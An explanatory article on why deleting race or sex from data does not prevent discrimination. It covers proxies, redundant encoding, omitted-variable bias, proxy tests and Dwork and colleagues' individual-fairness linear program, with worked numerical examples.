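# Fairness through awareness, and why removing sensitive attributes does not remove them from data

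## What does it mean for a decision to be blind to race or sex?

In the study of fair decision-making, blindness is the policy of withholding a sensitive attribute from a decision rule. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which a decision should not unfairly depend. A lender follows this policy when it leaves race off its application form, as does a programmer who deletes the sex column from a dataset before fitting a statistical model. Computer scientists also call the policy "fairness through unawareness". Dwork, Hardt and colleagues published an influential critique of it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), taking their motivating example from a newspaper article about credit cards.

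The Wall Street Journal article *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only* (Steel and Angwin, 2010) described how a company called x+1 guessed what kind of customer a web visitor was. When somebody opened the credit-card page of the bank Capital One, x+1 scanned the information passing between that person's computer and the page, and looked up the computer's ZIP code. It then used data from the consumer researcher Nielsen to place the visitor in one of 66 demographic groups. The process took a fifth of a second, without the visitor typing anything. Capital One used the result to choose which cards to show first.

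The Journal asked eight people to try it. Carrie Isaac, a young mother in Colorado Springs, was assigned to the segment "White Picket Fences", which had a median household income of $53,901, and Capital One showed her some of its least generous cards. Thomas Burney, a Colorado building contractor, was assigned to "God's Country" and saw a platinum card with no annual fee and no interest at the start. Isaac agreed that the cards for "average" credit suited her, since she and her husband used only debit cards. Capital One said that visitors could apply for any card they liked and that it did not use x+1 in lending decisions.

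x+1 also said that none of its credit-card services used gender, ethnicity or age data. By its own account, then, the system was blind. Yet Nielsen described the people in White Picket Fences as 25 to 44 years old and those in God's Country as 35 to 54, so a bank that picks cards by segment is picking them partly by age band, whether or not anyone supplied an age. (The guess could be wrong: Burney was 28.) Another tester, Teresa Britton, is white and has a Black husband. Her segment came with the suggestion that she might buy rap music and read a hip-hop magazine, which she called stereotypical.

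The article does not claim that Capital One treated any group worse, and eight testers are too few to show it. Dwork and colleagues worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups into less advantageous credit offers. A company could do that without recording anyone's race.

### Classifiers, training data and proxies

A classifier is a rule that assigns each person to a category, such as "approve" or "refuse". Software usually derives the rule from training data, which are records of past cases and their outcomes. Pitassi and Zemel, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, give the standard notation in their lecture *Introduction to Fairness* (2019). *X* is the data about a person, such as income and address. *Y* is the label to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. *Ŷ* is the model's prediction, and *A* is the sensitive attribute. A blind classifier computes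 *Ŷ* from *X* alone, with *A* left out of *X*.

The label often comes from earlier human decisions, so the model learns those decisions, including their faults. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, give the example of employers who refuse pregnant women certain jobs. The historical records will strongly associate pregnancy with refusal, and a model that fits them well will turn the malpractice into a general rule.

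A blind rule gives the same decision to any two people with the same permissible traits, so *Xᵢ* = *Xⱼ* implies *Ŷᵢ* = *Ŷⱼ*. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) defines "anti-classification" this way and points out that a rule giving everybody the same decision satisfies it trivially. The condition doesn't specify which traits should be permissible. That choice matters a lot because traits can be proxies, which are variables or combinations of variables that carry information about a sensitive attribute. Height is a proxy for sex, and in a segregated city, neighbourhood is a proxy for race.

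Definitions of blindness differ on whether a decision must also avoid proxies for race or sex. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) define anti-classification as making no explicit use of protected attributes or their proxies. This demands far more than deleting one column, because someone must first decide which variables count as proxies. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes between omitting a variable and making the output immune to it, which means that outcomes do not observably differ by race. Blindness ordinarily means omission, and this is also the sense that Dwork and colleagues criticized.

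### The case for blindness

Leaving race or sex out of the inputs to a decision is easy, and an inspector can check for it by reading the list of inputs, without using statistics or first settling what a fair result would look like. Omission also fits the plainest reading of the law, because withholding a fact is the surest way to keep a decision-maker from acting on it. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page *What information is a card issuer not allowed to base decisions on*, a card issuer may not discriminate by age, sex, marital status, race, color, religion or national origin when granting credit or setting its terms.

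The law rests on the moral idea that a person's race or sex is not a reason for or against giving them a loan. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) treats fairness through unawareness as a form of anti-classification, the legal principle that classifying people by protected attributes is impermissible in itself. The rival principle, anti-subordination, holds that the law should counter the disadvantage of particular groups. Anti-classification applies equally to all groups, as US anti-discrimination law does on race and gender, and many landmark cases had white male plaintiffs. People who accept anti-classification will see blindness as a large part of what fairness requires, not merely as a rough way to get equal results.

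Blindness also makes sense where the danger is a human reader's prejudice. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024) sets out a two-step process for deciding whether to charge a suspect, with rules for redacting identifying information. State regulations require removing explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, skin tone and people's names. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested a redaction program, bc2, by comparing how well race could be predicted from case narratives before and after redaction. The program removed substantial race-related information, especially from reports that had carried a clear racial signal. Location remains a difficulty, since a prosecutor who knows the county may be able to guess an arrestee's race fairly well before opening the file. Still, the result supports blindness,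 because hiding an attribute can reduce what a reader learns about it, even if some information remains.

Companies use the same reasoning. In 2019 customers complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that gender was not an input to its scoring model, according to the Center for Financial Inclusion's *Reducing Bias in Algorithmic Decisions Cannot Rely on Blind Approaches*. New York's financial regulator investigated and in March 2021 found no violation of fair-lending law, according to the law firm Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021). The bank's reply alone could not have established this, because leaving gender out of a model does not show whether the remaining inputs disadvantage women.

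US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines disparate treatment as intentional harm based on race, sex or another forbidden ground. Disparate impact is disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a policy that looks neutral, whatever the intent.

Suppose an employer requires stockroom workers to be six feet tall. The rule never mentions sex and excludes far more women than men. The employer must then show that the work needs tall people, and the applicants can still win by showing that step stools would serve as well. The Supreme Court first applied the doctrine in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, against job criteria that eliminated Black applicants disproportionately and had no significant relation to job performance. European Union law has a similar concept,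 indirect discrimination, which *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015) illustrates with loan refusals by ZIP code. (US federal agencies have lately stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules, the Federal Trade Commission among them, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026), though private plaintiffs can still sue under several statutes.)

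Blindness to race or sex is a good defence against a charge of disparate treatment, but hardly a defence against one of disparate impact. A six-foot height requirement, for example, is blind to sex but excludes far more women than men.

### Deleting a column, de-identifying a record, preventing inference

Researchers commonly measure how well a proxy predicts a sensitive attribute with the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a model scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model reads six loan files with the sex column deleted and gives each a score that is meant to be higher for women. The three women score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three men score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The first woman outscores all three men and the other two women outscore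 two men each, so the woman scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, and the AUC is about 0.78.

A rule for guessing who belongs to a group can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. A rule that flags 90 percent of the group's members and 10 percent of everyone else has an AUC of 0.90. If the group has 100 members in a population of 10,000, the rule flags 90 of them and 990 other people, so eleven out of every twelve people it flags are outside the group.

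This measure helps distinguish operations that people often confuse. Deleting a column removes one field from the data. De-identification removes names, numbers and other details that could reveal whose record it is. Attribute inference means working out a person's characteristic, such as race, from other data, without necessarily learning who the person is. To prevent it, the data left in the record must not predict the characteristic much better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5.

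Removing the race column, removing identifying details and preventing race from being inferred are different things, and doing one does not guarantee the others. A loan file without its race column may still hold a name and street address, which identify the applicant and also hint at race. A file without a name and address is de-identified but may still have a race column. A file with none of the three may still allow a good guess at race from the remaining data.

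The x+1 case shows both attribute inference and the risk of identification in one record. The company held no names, but the code that passed between Burney's computer and the bank's page contained his town, an income level of "uppermid" and the fact that he had been to college. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, then asked how close the record came to identifying Burney. Each "bit" of information halves the pool of candidates, and about 33 bits are enough to single out one person in the world. Burney's small town and his Nielsen segment supplied about 26.5 bits, which left about 64 people. One more fact, such as his age, would probably have identified him.

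### From redlining to a formal alternative

Lenders discriminated through proxies long before computers. Redlining is the practice of arbitrarily denying or limiting financial services to certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are people of color or poor. A bank can redline without asking applicants their race, because it can base its decisions on where they live.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, brought the problem to data mining, the automatic extraction of patterns from large datasets. They showed that removing all discriminatory attributes is "not enough" when other background knowledge is available. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) credits the group with the first data-mining methods for discovering discrimination.

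Their extended version of 2010 gives an example with invented figures. In a dataset of credit decisions for New York City, 25 percent of people are in the bad-credit class, but in one neighbourhood the figure is 95 percent. The dataset has no race column, but census data show that 80 percent of the neighbourhood's residents are Black. Out of every 100 residents, then, 80 are Black and only five are outside the bad-credit class. Even if all five are Black, the other 75 Black residents, or about 94 percent, must be in it. An analyst can therefore prove, without seeing anyone's race, that the rate among the neighbourhood's Black residents is at least 3.7 times the city's rate.

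The lender could produce these figures while treating Black and white neighbours the same. In the case just described, the 20 other residents are all in the bad class too. The disparity comes from who lives in the neighbourhood, so comparing neighbours with one another would not reveal it.

Ruggieri and colleagues meant the calculation as a tool for auditors, and it shows a drawback of blindness, which is that auditors lack the missing column too. When the Federal Reserve examined in 2010 whether the factors in credit scores had a disparate impact by race, age or sex, it had to add demographic information from the Social Security Administration and a private data company to more than 300,000 anonymous credit records.

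By 2016 the objection was standard. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) dismisses fairness through unawareness in one sentence because of redundant encoding, which means that other data contain the attribute's information. It cites the 2008 paper for this objection. Dwork and colleagues, who do not cite the 2008 paper, had reached the same objection by considering online advertising. They listed discrimination through redundant encoding in a "catalog of evils" and called it a successful attack on "fairness through blindness".

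"Fairness through Awareness" also proposed a formal alternative to blindness. The Pisa group's method searched past decisions for discrimination, while Dwork and colleagues set a condition that a classifier must meet from the outset. The condition is based on a public measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand, and a company that meets it is free to pursue its own interests.

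## Why does deleting a sensitive attribute not delete the information?

Deleting a sensitive attribute does not delete the information when other data also carry it, a problem called redundant encoding. Dwork and colleagues explained that a company that wants to treat a group worse can replace an explicit test for membership with a different test that is equivalent in practice. They thought this was a real danger online, where months or years of activity may contain a person's demographic group "holographically", meaning that it is spread across the whole history and no single entry reveals it.

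Dwork and colleagues gave the example of sexual orientation on Facebook. Profiles had one field for the user's sex and another for whether the user was interested in men or women, and they wrote that deleting both "almost surely does not hide homosexuality". They cited *Gaydar: Facebook friendships expose sexual orientation* (First Monday 14(10), 2009), in which the MIT students Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree analysed 4,080 profiles from the MIT network. Because people tend to befriend others like themselves (homophily), Jernigan and Mistree predicted a man's orientation from the share of his friends who identified as gay. Gay men had around seven times more gay friends than straight men on average, according to the website FlowingData.

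The study alone is weak evidence, and Dwork and colleagues called it "somewhat informal". Of the men in the sample, 1,544 described themselves as straight, 33 as gay and 21 as bisexual, according to an account on the blog Madisonian.net (2009). A rule that wrongly flagged one straight man in twenty as gay would flag 77 of them, more than twice the number of gay men. The students could not check all their predictions, as Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* noted, and Times Higher Education's *Too much information* reported that the method worked less well for lesbians and bisexual people. But the study does show that other people's profiles can encode a sensitive attribute, so a man who left his own field blank had not removed the information.

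Dwork and colleagues treat redlining as a well-known case of redundant encoding, in which neighbourhood stands in for race. They extend the term to cases where most of the people a lender cuts off are outside the minority, as long as the minority's share among them exceeds its share of the population. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of a city and 30 percent of one district, and a tenth of the city lives in that district. A lender that stops serving the district cuts off 30 percent of the group and about 8 percent of everybody else, although most of the people it cuts off are outside the group.

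Banks that practiced redlining usually did so knowingly. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) recounts that after American laws of the mid-twentieth century banned racial discrimination in finance, many firms refused to serve mainly Black areas because race and address were correlated. Software that learns from data can produce the same result without anyone intending it. The programmer specifies what to predict, and training keeps any combination of inputs that predicts it, whatever the reason. The resulting formula may be so complicated that nobody at the firm can say why an input matters. Dwork and colleagues made the same point about advertising, where the user, the ad network and the advertiser may all be unaware that the data encodes a sensitive attribute, even though this affects which offers people see.

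### Weak proxies add up

A single strong proxy, such as a segregated neighbourhood, is easy to spot. Large datasets also contain many weak proxies, which together can identify a group just as well. Suppose a file records yes/no features, such as whether a person reads a certain magazine or shops at a certain store. Each feature is present in 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, and the groups are equally large. Suppose also that the features are independent within each group, so that members of A who read the magazine, for example, are as likely to shop at the store as members who don't.

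Someone who sees one feature and guesses A when it is present and B when it is absent will be right 60 percent of the time. With three features, the natural method is to take a majority vote of the three guesses. All three are correct with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are correct with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the vote is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 25 features it is right about 85 percent of the time, and with 101 about 98 percent.

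The vote becomes more accurate with more features because quadrupling their number quadruples the distance between the groups' averages but only doubles the standard deviation (the typical scatter around the average). Out of 25 features, members of A have 15 on average and members of B have 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the two groups overlap a good deal. Out of 101 features, the averages are 60.6 and 40.4, and the standard deviation is only 4.9. No single feature predicts the group well, and after deleting any ten of the 101, the vote would still be right about 97 percent of the time.

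Real features are seldom independent. The magazine's readers and the store's customers may be largely the same people, and then the second feature adds little to the first. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the variance of the count (the square of the scatter) rises by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.1, which is 11 when *n* is 101. The 101 features are then equivalent to only about nine independent ones, and the vote is right roughly 73 percent of the time. Adding more such features hardly helps, because accuracy levels off near 74 percent. If all the features are copies of one another, accuracy stays at 60 percent.

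Correlation between features can also help a model identify the group. Suppose two features are each present in half of A and half of B, but members of A always have both or neither, while members of B always have exactly one. The two features together identify the group perfectly, but checking columns one at a time would miss this because neither feature helps on its own.

How much information about a deleted attribute remains depends on the data, and researchers have measured it in medical images, clinical notes and other records. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) write in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* that any protected class is likely to be predictable from the input features if there are enough of them.

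### Proxies absorb the deleted attribute's effect

A model may contain everything needed to guess a person's group without its decisions depending on the guess. They come to depend on it when the outcomes in the training data depended on the group. Suppose that a lender used to approve 70 percent of applicants from group A and 50 percent from group B, and that nothing else about the applicants made any difference. The lender now deletes the group column and trains a model on one remaining feature, a flag for living in a certain neighbourhood. The flag marks 20 percent of A and 80 percent of B. With 100 applicants from each group, the records look like this:

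| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 people, 56 approved | 20 people, 14 approved |
| Group B | 20 people, 10 approved | 80 people, 40 approved |
| Both groups | 100 people, 66 approved | 100 people, 54 approved |

The model can use only the bottom row. It predicts a 66 percent chance of approval for people without the flag and 54 percent for people with it. The average prediction is therefore 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 54 = 63.6 percent for members of A and 0.2 × 66 + 0.8 × 54 = 56.4 percent for members of B. Deleting the attribute reduces the gap from 20 points to 7.2, even though the attribute was its only cause.

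When the flag is right about a share *a* of each group, the remaining gap is the original gap times (2*a* − 1)². Here *a* is 0.8, so the remaining gap is 20 × 0.6², or 7.2 points. The majority vote over 101 weak features is 98 percent accurate, so using it as the flag would preserve about 18.4 of the 20 points. One of those features alone would preserve less than one point. In this example, deleting the sensitive attribute reduces the gap, but the reduction gets smaller as the proxies become more accurate.

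These figures are average predictions, and lenders have to turn predictions into decisions. If this one approves everybody whose predicted chance is above 60 percent, it will approve all the people without the flag and none of those with it. That means 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B, a gap three times as wide as the one in the old decisions. (Had the lender kept the group column, the same cut-off would have approved all of A and none of B.)

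This effect is called omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a factor that influences the outcome, it attributes part of that factor's effect to the remaining factors that correlate with it. A regression on both columns of the lender's records would give the flag a coefficient of 0 and membership of B a coefficient of −20 points. Without the group column, the flag's coefficient becomes −20 × 0.6 = −12, because the proportion of B is 60 points higher among flagged people than among the rest. Members of B are also 60 points more likely to carry the flag, so the predicted gap between the groups is 12 × 0.6, or 7.2 points again.

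Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, described the problem of proxies as "simply classic omitted variable bias". They proposed a method meant to eliminate proxy effects with less loss of accuracy than a ban on the contentious variables, and illustrated it with data from a US programme for profiling unemployed workers. Such a remedy is possible with the lender's records. If the lender includes the group column when fitting the regression, the flag gets its proper coefficient of zero. The lender can then enter the same average group value for every applicant when making predictions, and the model predicts 60 percent for everybody. However, the lender must hold the sensitive attribute while building the model, which a strict policy of blindness forbids.

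The calculation depends on both the flag and past approvals being correlated with group membership. If the lender had approved 60 percent of both groups, the flag would not have helped predict approval, and the model would have given it no weight. Researchers have simulated the same process in medicine, with biased treatment decisions in place of loan approvals.

### Ignoring the group causes errors of its own

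Ignoring a sensitive attribute can also harm a group when the remaining data does not reveal who belongs to it. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose culture steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented students into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that wants talented people but does not know about the minority's culture may select for finance and so choose the wrong members of the minority.

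Suppose there are 900 students in the majority and 100 in the minority, half of each group is talented, and the steering is perfect. A model trained without the group column will learn that finance students are talented, since 450 of the 500 are. The rule "choose the finance students" is right about 90 percent of students overall, but wrong about every member of the minority. It also satisfies statistical parity, the property that each group receives each outcome at the same rate, since it selects half of each group. Someone who checked only overall accuracy and selection rates would therefore miss the problem.

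In this case the field of study contains no information about the group, because half of each group studies finance. The errors occur because the model has no access to group membership. A redundant encoding would help, since a flexible model could use it to infer which pattern applies to each student. The straightforward remedy is to use the attribute, but this carries legal risk in the United States. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) comment that deciding explicitly by group membership may count as disparate treatment, though if nobody is treated unjustly there may be nobody to bring a case.

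Perfect steering is an extreme assumption. With milder steering, the blind rule would still serve the minority worse, as long as the same feature means different things in the two groups and the majority supplies most of the training data.

### When does using a proxy count as discrimination?

Almost everything correlates with race or sex to some degree, so a ban on every correlated feature would leave little to decide with. Datta and colleagues require two properties before they say that a model uses a proxy. Some part of its calculation must be strongly associated with the protected group, and that part must have a causal influence on the output. They illustrate this with a bank that considers ZIP codes, two of them mainly white and two mainly Black:

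- If the bank refuses applicants from both Black ZIP codes, it is using a proxy for race.
- If it accepts one white and one Black ZIP code, perhaps because both are suburban, it is not. The bank could have inferred race from its data but its rule does not do so.
- The bank might also accept keen applicants from white ZIP codes and refuse keen ones from Black ZIP codes, then hide this by doing the reverse with people who have little interest in a loan and would probably decline one. If half of each group is keen, approval rates come out equal by race. The rule still sorts people by race on the way to its decision, so Datta and colleagues count it as proxy use.

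An auditor who sees only the decisions and the applicants' race could not tell the last two banks apart. Datta and colleagues therefore inspect the program, one sub-calculation at a time. They score how well each sub-calculation and the group predict each other, from 0 (independent) to 1 (a perfect proxy). They also measure the sub-calculation's influence, which is the probability that the decision would change if its result were replaced with that of another randomly chosen person. They report any sub-calculation that exceeds a set threshold on both measures.

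Researchers tested the effect of deleting gender from the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark that records whether each of roughly 48,000 people earns more than $50,000 a year. They imagined a bank that lends to people with a high predicted income, deleted the gender column and trained a decision tree, a model that asks a series of yes/no questions. The tree's first question was about relationship status. That column's possible values include "husband" and "wife", so it still contained information about gender.

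The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz use a narrower definition, which depends on why a feature is useful. A firm discriminates by proxy when a neutral-looking practice helps it at least partly *because* the practice disadvantages a protected group. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join. If the insurer added genetic test results to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genes. If the insurer added race instead, membership would predict claims just as well as before. On this definition, the insurer is not discriminating by proxy for race, even though Black applicants may suffer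 disproportionately.

The test is to add the protected attribute to the model and see whether the suspect feature still predicts the outcome. The neighbourhood flag fails, since its coefficient goes from −12 to 0 once the group column is back. The definitions can give different results for the same feature. An employer's height requirement that excludes most women would be proxy use under Datta and colleagues' definition if its association with sex is strong enough, but it would not be proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's if the job really needs tall people. Datta and colleagues allow for such cases by having a human judge decide whether business necessity or something else excuses each detected proxy.

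### The reply that a proxy can be a legitimate predictor

Lenders and insurers can answer that a feature may correlate with race and also matter in its own right. This is often true, but it justifies only the part of the feature's predictive power that doesn't come from its correlation with race. If living in the flagged neighbourhood in the lending example had itself lowered approval by 5 points in both groups, a model without the group column would give the flag a coefficient of −17. Five of those points would be the neighbourhood's own effect, and the other 12 would come from the missing group column.

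Credit scores in car and home insurance show how hard it can be to identify proxy discrimination. The scores predict claims, and Prince and Schwarcz think it almost certain that using them disadvantages minority and low-income customers. Critics say the scores predict claims because they are proxies for race or income. Insurers may believe the scores work by measuring how careful a customer is, and Prince and Schwarcz find that much of the available evidence favours this explanation. So the disparity is real, but it is probably not proxy discrimination on their definition. US state insurance law generally gives the customers who pay more no claim for disparate impact.

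The reply is weaker in two situations. One is when the model predicts a past human decision, as in the lending example. The flag there predicts approval well, but it predicts only how the lender used to treat group B, so its accuracy is no evidence that it measures anything a lender should care about. Accuracy would be better evidence if the model were trained on repayment.

The other case is where the law forbids using a trait even though it is informative. US health insurers may not set prices by medical history or genetic test results, both of which predict medical costs. Prince and Schwarcz argue that such laws are meant to protect people from a particular outcome, like losing affordable cover after a bad test result. A proxy that brings about the same outcome therefore defeats the law however accurate it is, because lawmakers have already chosen to give up some accuracy. *Proxy Discrimination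 After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could cap how much proxy power a variable may have, which would at least change the question from whether a variable is a proxy to how strong a proxy it is.

### Testing the remaining data

Feldman and colleagues devised a test that measures how well the remaining data predict the deleted attribute. A regulator can run it without seeing a company's algorithm. If those data don't distinguish the groups, no decision rule that uses only those data can treat the groups very differently.

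They measure prediction by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 0. For a yes/no prediction, the AUC is one minus this rate. They measure disparate impact by the "80 percent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a selection process is suspect if the minority's selection rate is at most 80 percent of the majority's.

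A short calculation links the two. Suppose that a hiring rule selects a share β of the minority and breaks the 80 percent rule, so that it selects at least β/0.8, or 1.25β, of the majority. Now use the hiring decision to guess people's group, by calling everybody who was hired a member of the majority and everybody else a member of the minority. The guess is wrong for a share β of the minority and for at most 1 − 1.25β of the majority. Its balanced error rate is therefore at most

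(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8.

So any decision rule that breaks the 80 percent rule also predicts the group with an error no higher than this. If the best predictor has a higher error, therefore, no decision rule with that selection rate can break the 80 percent rule, and the dataset passes. When β is one half, the threshold is 0.4375. The neighbourhood flag has a balanced error rate of 0.2, so it fails by a wide margin. The standard is demanding, because data that predict the group only a little better than chance can still allow a violation.

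Feldman and colleagues ran the test on the Adult data, on 1,000 German credit records and on the exam results of 118 firefighters from a Supreme Court case, *Ricci v. DeStefano*. They also made versions of each dataset in which the protected attribute was harder to predict. A few of the altered versions that passed the test led to models that broke the 80 percent rule, but only narrowly. All the original datasets led to decisions that broke the rule, even with the protected attributes deleted. For the Adult data, they had also removed every column of unordered categories, which would include the "husband" and "wife" column, so the disparity there did not depend on that obvious proxy. These results do not show how much of each disparity came from proxies and how much from real differences in, for example, hours worked.

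If the data fail the test, some rule could use them to discriminate, though a particular company's rule may well not do so. A pass is less reassuring when the predictor is crude, because a better one might find a pattern it missed. Feldman and colleagues see an advantage in relying on a predictor, because improvements in machine learning that make hidden proxies easier to exploit also make them easier to detect. The test does not detect the errors in the talent example. Field of study there predicts the group no better than chance, so the data pass, even though the rule is wrong about every student in the minority.

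### When deletion works

Deleting an attribute prevents its direct use. It also prevents indirect use if the remaining data, taken together, carry no information about the attribute. That condition is most plausible when there are few inputs and someone has considered each one. Prince and Schwarcz accept that unintentional proxy discrimination by human decision-makers is uncommon, and that checking for obvious proxies like ZIP codes can typically prevent it. They think such checks are not enough for a model with thousands of inputs, because training will find less obvious proxies.

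Deleting an attribute can work even where good proxies exist, as long as the attribute would add nothing to the prediction. Suppose a job requires tall people and the employer's software has no data on height. Sex then helps predict who is suitable, and if it is deleted, the software can use a proxy such as applicants' Netflix viewing. Once the employer records height, neither sex nor its proxies improve the prediction. Car insurance may be moving the same way. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, so sex predicts claims, but devices that record sudden stops measure careful driving more directly. No more direct measure can replace the gene for Huntington's disease, because the gene almost always causes the illness in people who carry it. An insurer's model that isn't given the gene will use any proxy in the data, such as visits to a support group's website.

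Prince and Schwarcz conclude that proxy discrimination is "virtually inevitable" when a forbidden trait has predictive power that no permitted data capture more directly. Their argument is based on how training works and assumes that usable proxies are present. Datta and colleagues found a case where deleting gender left decisions with very little association with it. They used 125 Japanese credit applications, for which an expert's rules had explicitly rejected unmarried women without jobs. After they deleted gender and trained a decision tree, the tree's decisions had an association with gender of only 0.005 on their scale from 0 to 1. The strongest trace of gender they reported was a question about joblessness, at 0.020, which a lender could probably justify. The test was small, and they could run it only because they still had the gender column to compare with the decisions.

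## What is fairness through awareness?

Fairness through awareness, proposed by Dwork and colleagues, is the rule that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision must have similar chances of each outcome. Unlike blindness, the rule doesn't restrict the data a classifier may use, only the decisions it makes. Researchers also call it individual fairness because it compares pairs of people rather than group averages.

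### What "awareness" refers to

Dwork and colleagues write that the "awareness" in their title comes from a similarity metric, a function that measures how different any two people are for one particular decision. They assume that somebody has defined this metric. They do not mean that a fair model should simply receive race or sex as an input, though the phrase may suggest this.

The metric may use race or sex where these help compare people correctly. In the earlier example of talented students, an accurate metric would place the minority's engineering students close to the majority's finance students, and computing it requires knowing who belongs to the minority. Dwork and colleagues also mention admissions offices that add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups, which changes which students count as similar.

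Several later works get this wrong. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) defines fairness through awareness as giving similar outcomes to people with "similar non-sensitive attributes". *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) also defines similarity by non-sensitive features. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) acknowledges that experts are supposed to design the metric, but argues that bans on sensitive attributes encourage fairness through awareness by steering insurers towards non-protected variables.

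This misreading allows proxies for race to affect decisions. If the metric compares applicants on every column except race, two people who differ only in their neighbourhood count as different, so a lender could treat them differently and still satisfy the rule.

A metric may leave out sensitive attributes when they are irrelevant to the task. In a hiring example in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) measure similarity by education and job experience alone. Their metric also leaves out age and marital status, which were both in the data.

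### The Lipschitz condition

The classifier *M* gives each person *x* a probability for each possible outcome. These probabilities together are written *M*(*x*), and a random draw then settles the actual decision. The metric *d* gives the distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between two people, and a second function, *D*, gives the distance between two sets of probabilities. The rule is that for every pair of people,

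*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

This is called the Lipschitz condition, after the mathematical term for a function that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor (here 1). *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still treats it as the standard formulation of individual fairness.

The simplest choice of *D* is the total variation distance. For two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q*, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

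*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|, summed over all outcomes *a*.

Suppose an advertising network sorts visitors into three categories. One visitor has a 50, 30 and 20 percent chance of landing in each, and another has a 40, 30 and 30 percent chance. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences (10, 0 and 10 points), or 0.1. It is also the largest gap between the two visitors' chances of landing in any set of categories. With only two outcomes, such as approval and refusal, it is the difference between two people's chances of approval.

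The condition requires identical chances for two people at distance 0 and places no limit on the difference for two people at distance 1. It never requires a decision-maker to treat different people differently, so giving everybody the same chances always satisfies it. It also does not favour the better qualified. Dwork and colleagues point out that two advertisers could share one metric of creditworthiness while one seeks customers with good credit and the other seeks customers with poor credit.

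A classifier can satisfy statistical parity and still violate this condition. In a hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, the classifier hires one of three women and one of three men, so it satisfies statistical parity. But one woman and one man have the same education and experience, so the distance between them is 0, yet the classifier scores her at 0.4 and him at 0.7. Another such pair has scores of 0.9 for the woman and 0.2 for the man. If the scores are the chances of being hired, both pairs violate the condition, the first at the woman's expense and the second at the man's.

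### The fairness linear program

Many classifiers satisfy the condition for any given metric, and Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker have the one it likes best. The decision-maker supplies a loss function *L*(*x*, *a*), which gives its loss when person *x* receives outcome *a*. The problem is then to choose the probabilities that

- minimise the expected loss, averaged over all the people, where each person's expected loss is the sum of *L*(*x*, *a*) times the probability of *a*;
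- satisfy *D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair;
- are never negative and add up to 1 for each person.

This is a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to minimise is a weighted sum of the unknowns and each constraint limits such a sum. The absolute values fit this form because |*p* − *q*| ≤ 0.1 is the same as the two linear constraints *p* − *q* ≤ 0.1 and *q* − *p* ≤ 0.1. Standard software can solve such problems in time that grows polynomially with the number of people and outcomes.

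Suppose a lender has three applicants, with *d*(*x*, *y*) = 0.1, *d*(*y*, *z*) = 0.3 and *d*(*x*, *z*) = 0.4. Approving *x* is worth +1 to the lender, approving *y* −0.5 and approving *z* −2. Refusing an applicant is worth 0.

| | Value of approval | Chance of approval without the rule | Chance of approval with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | +1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| *y* | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| *z* | −2 | 0 | 0 |
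| Lender's expected value | | 1 | 0.25 |

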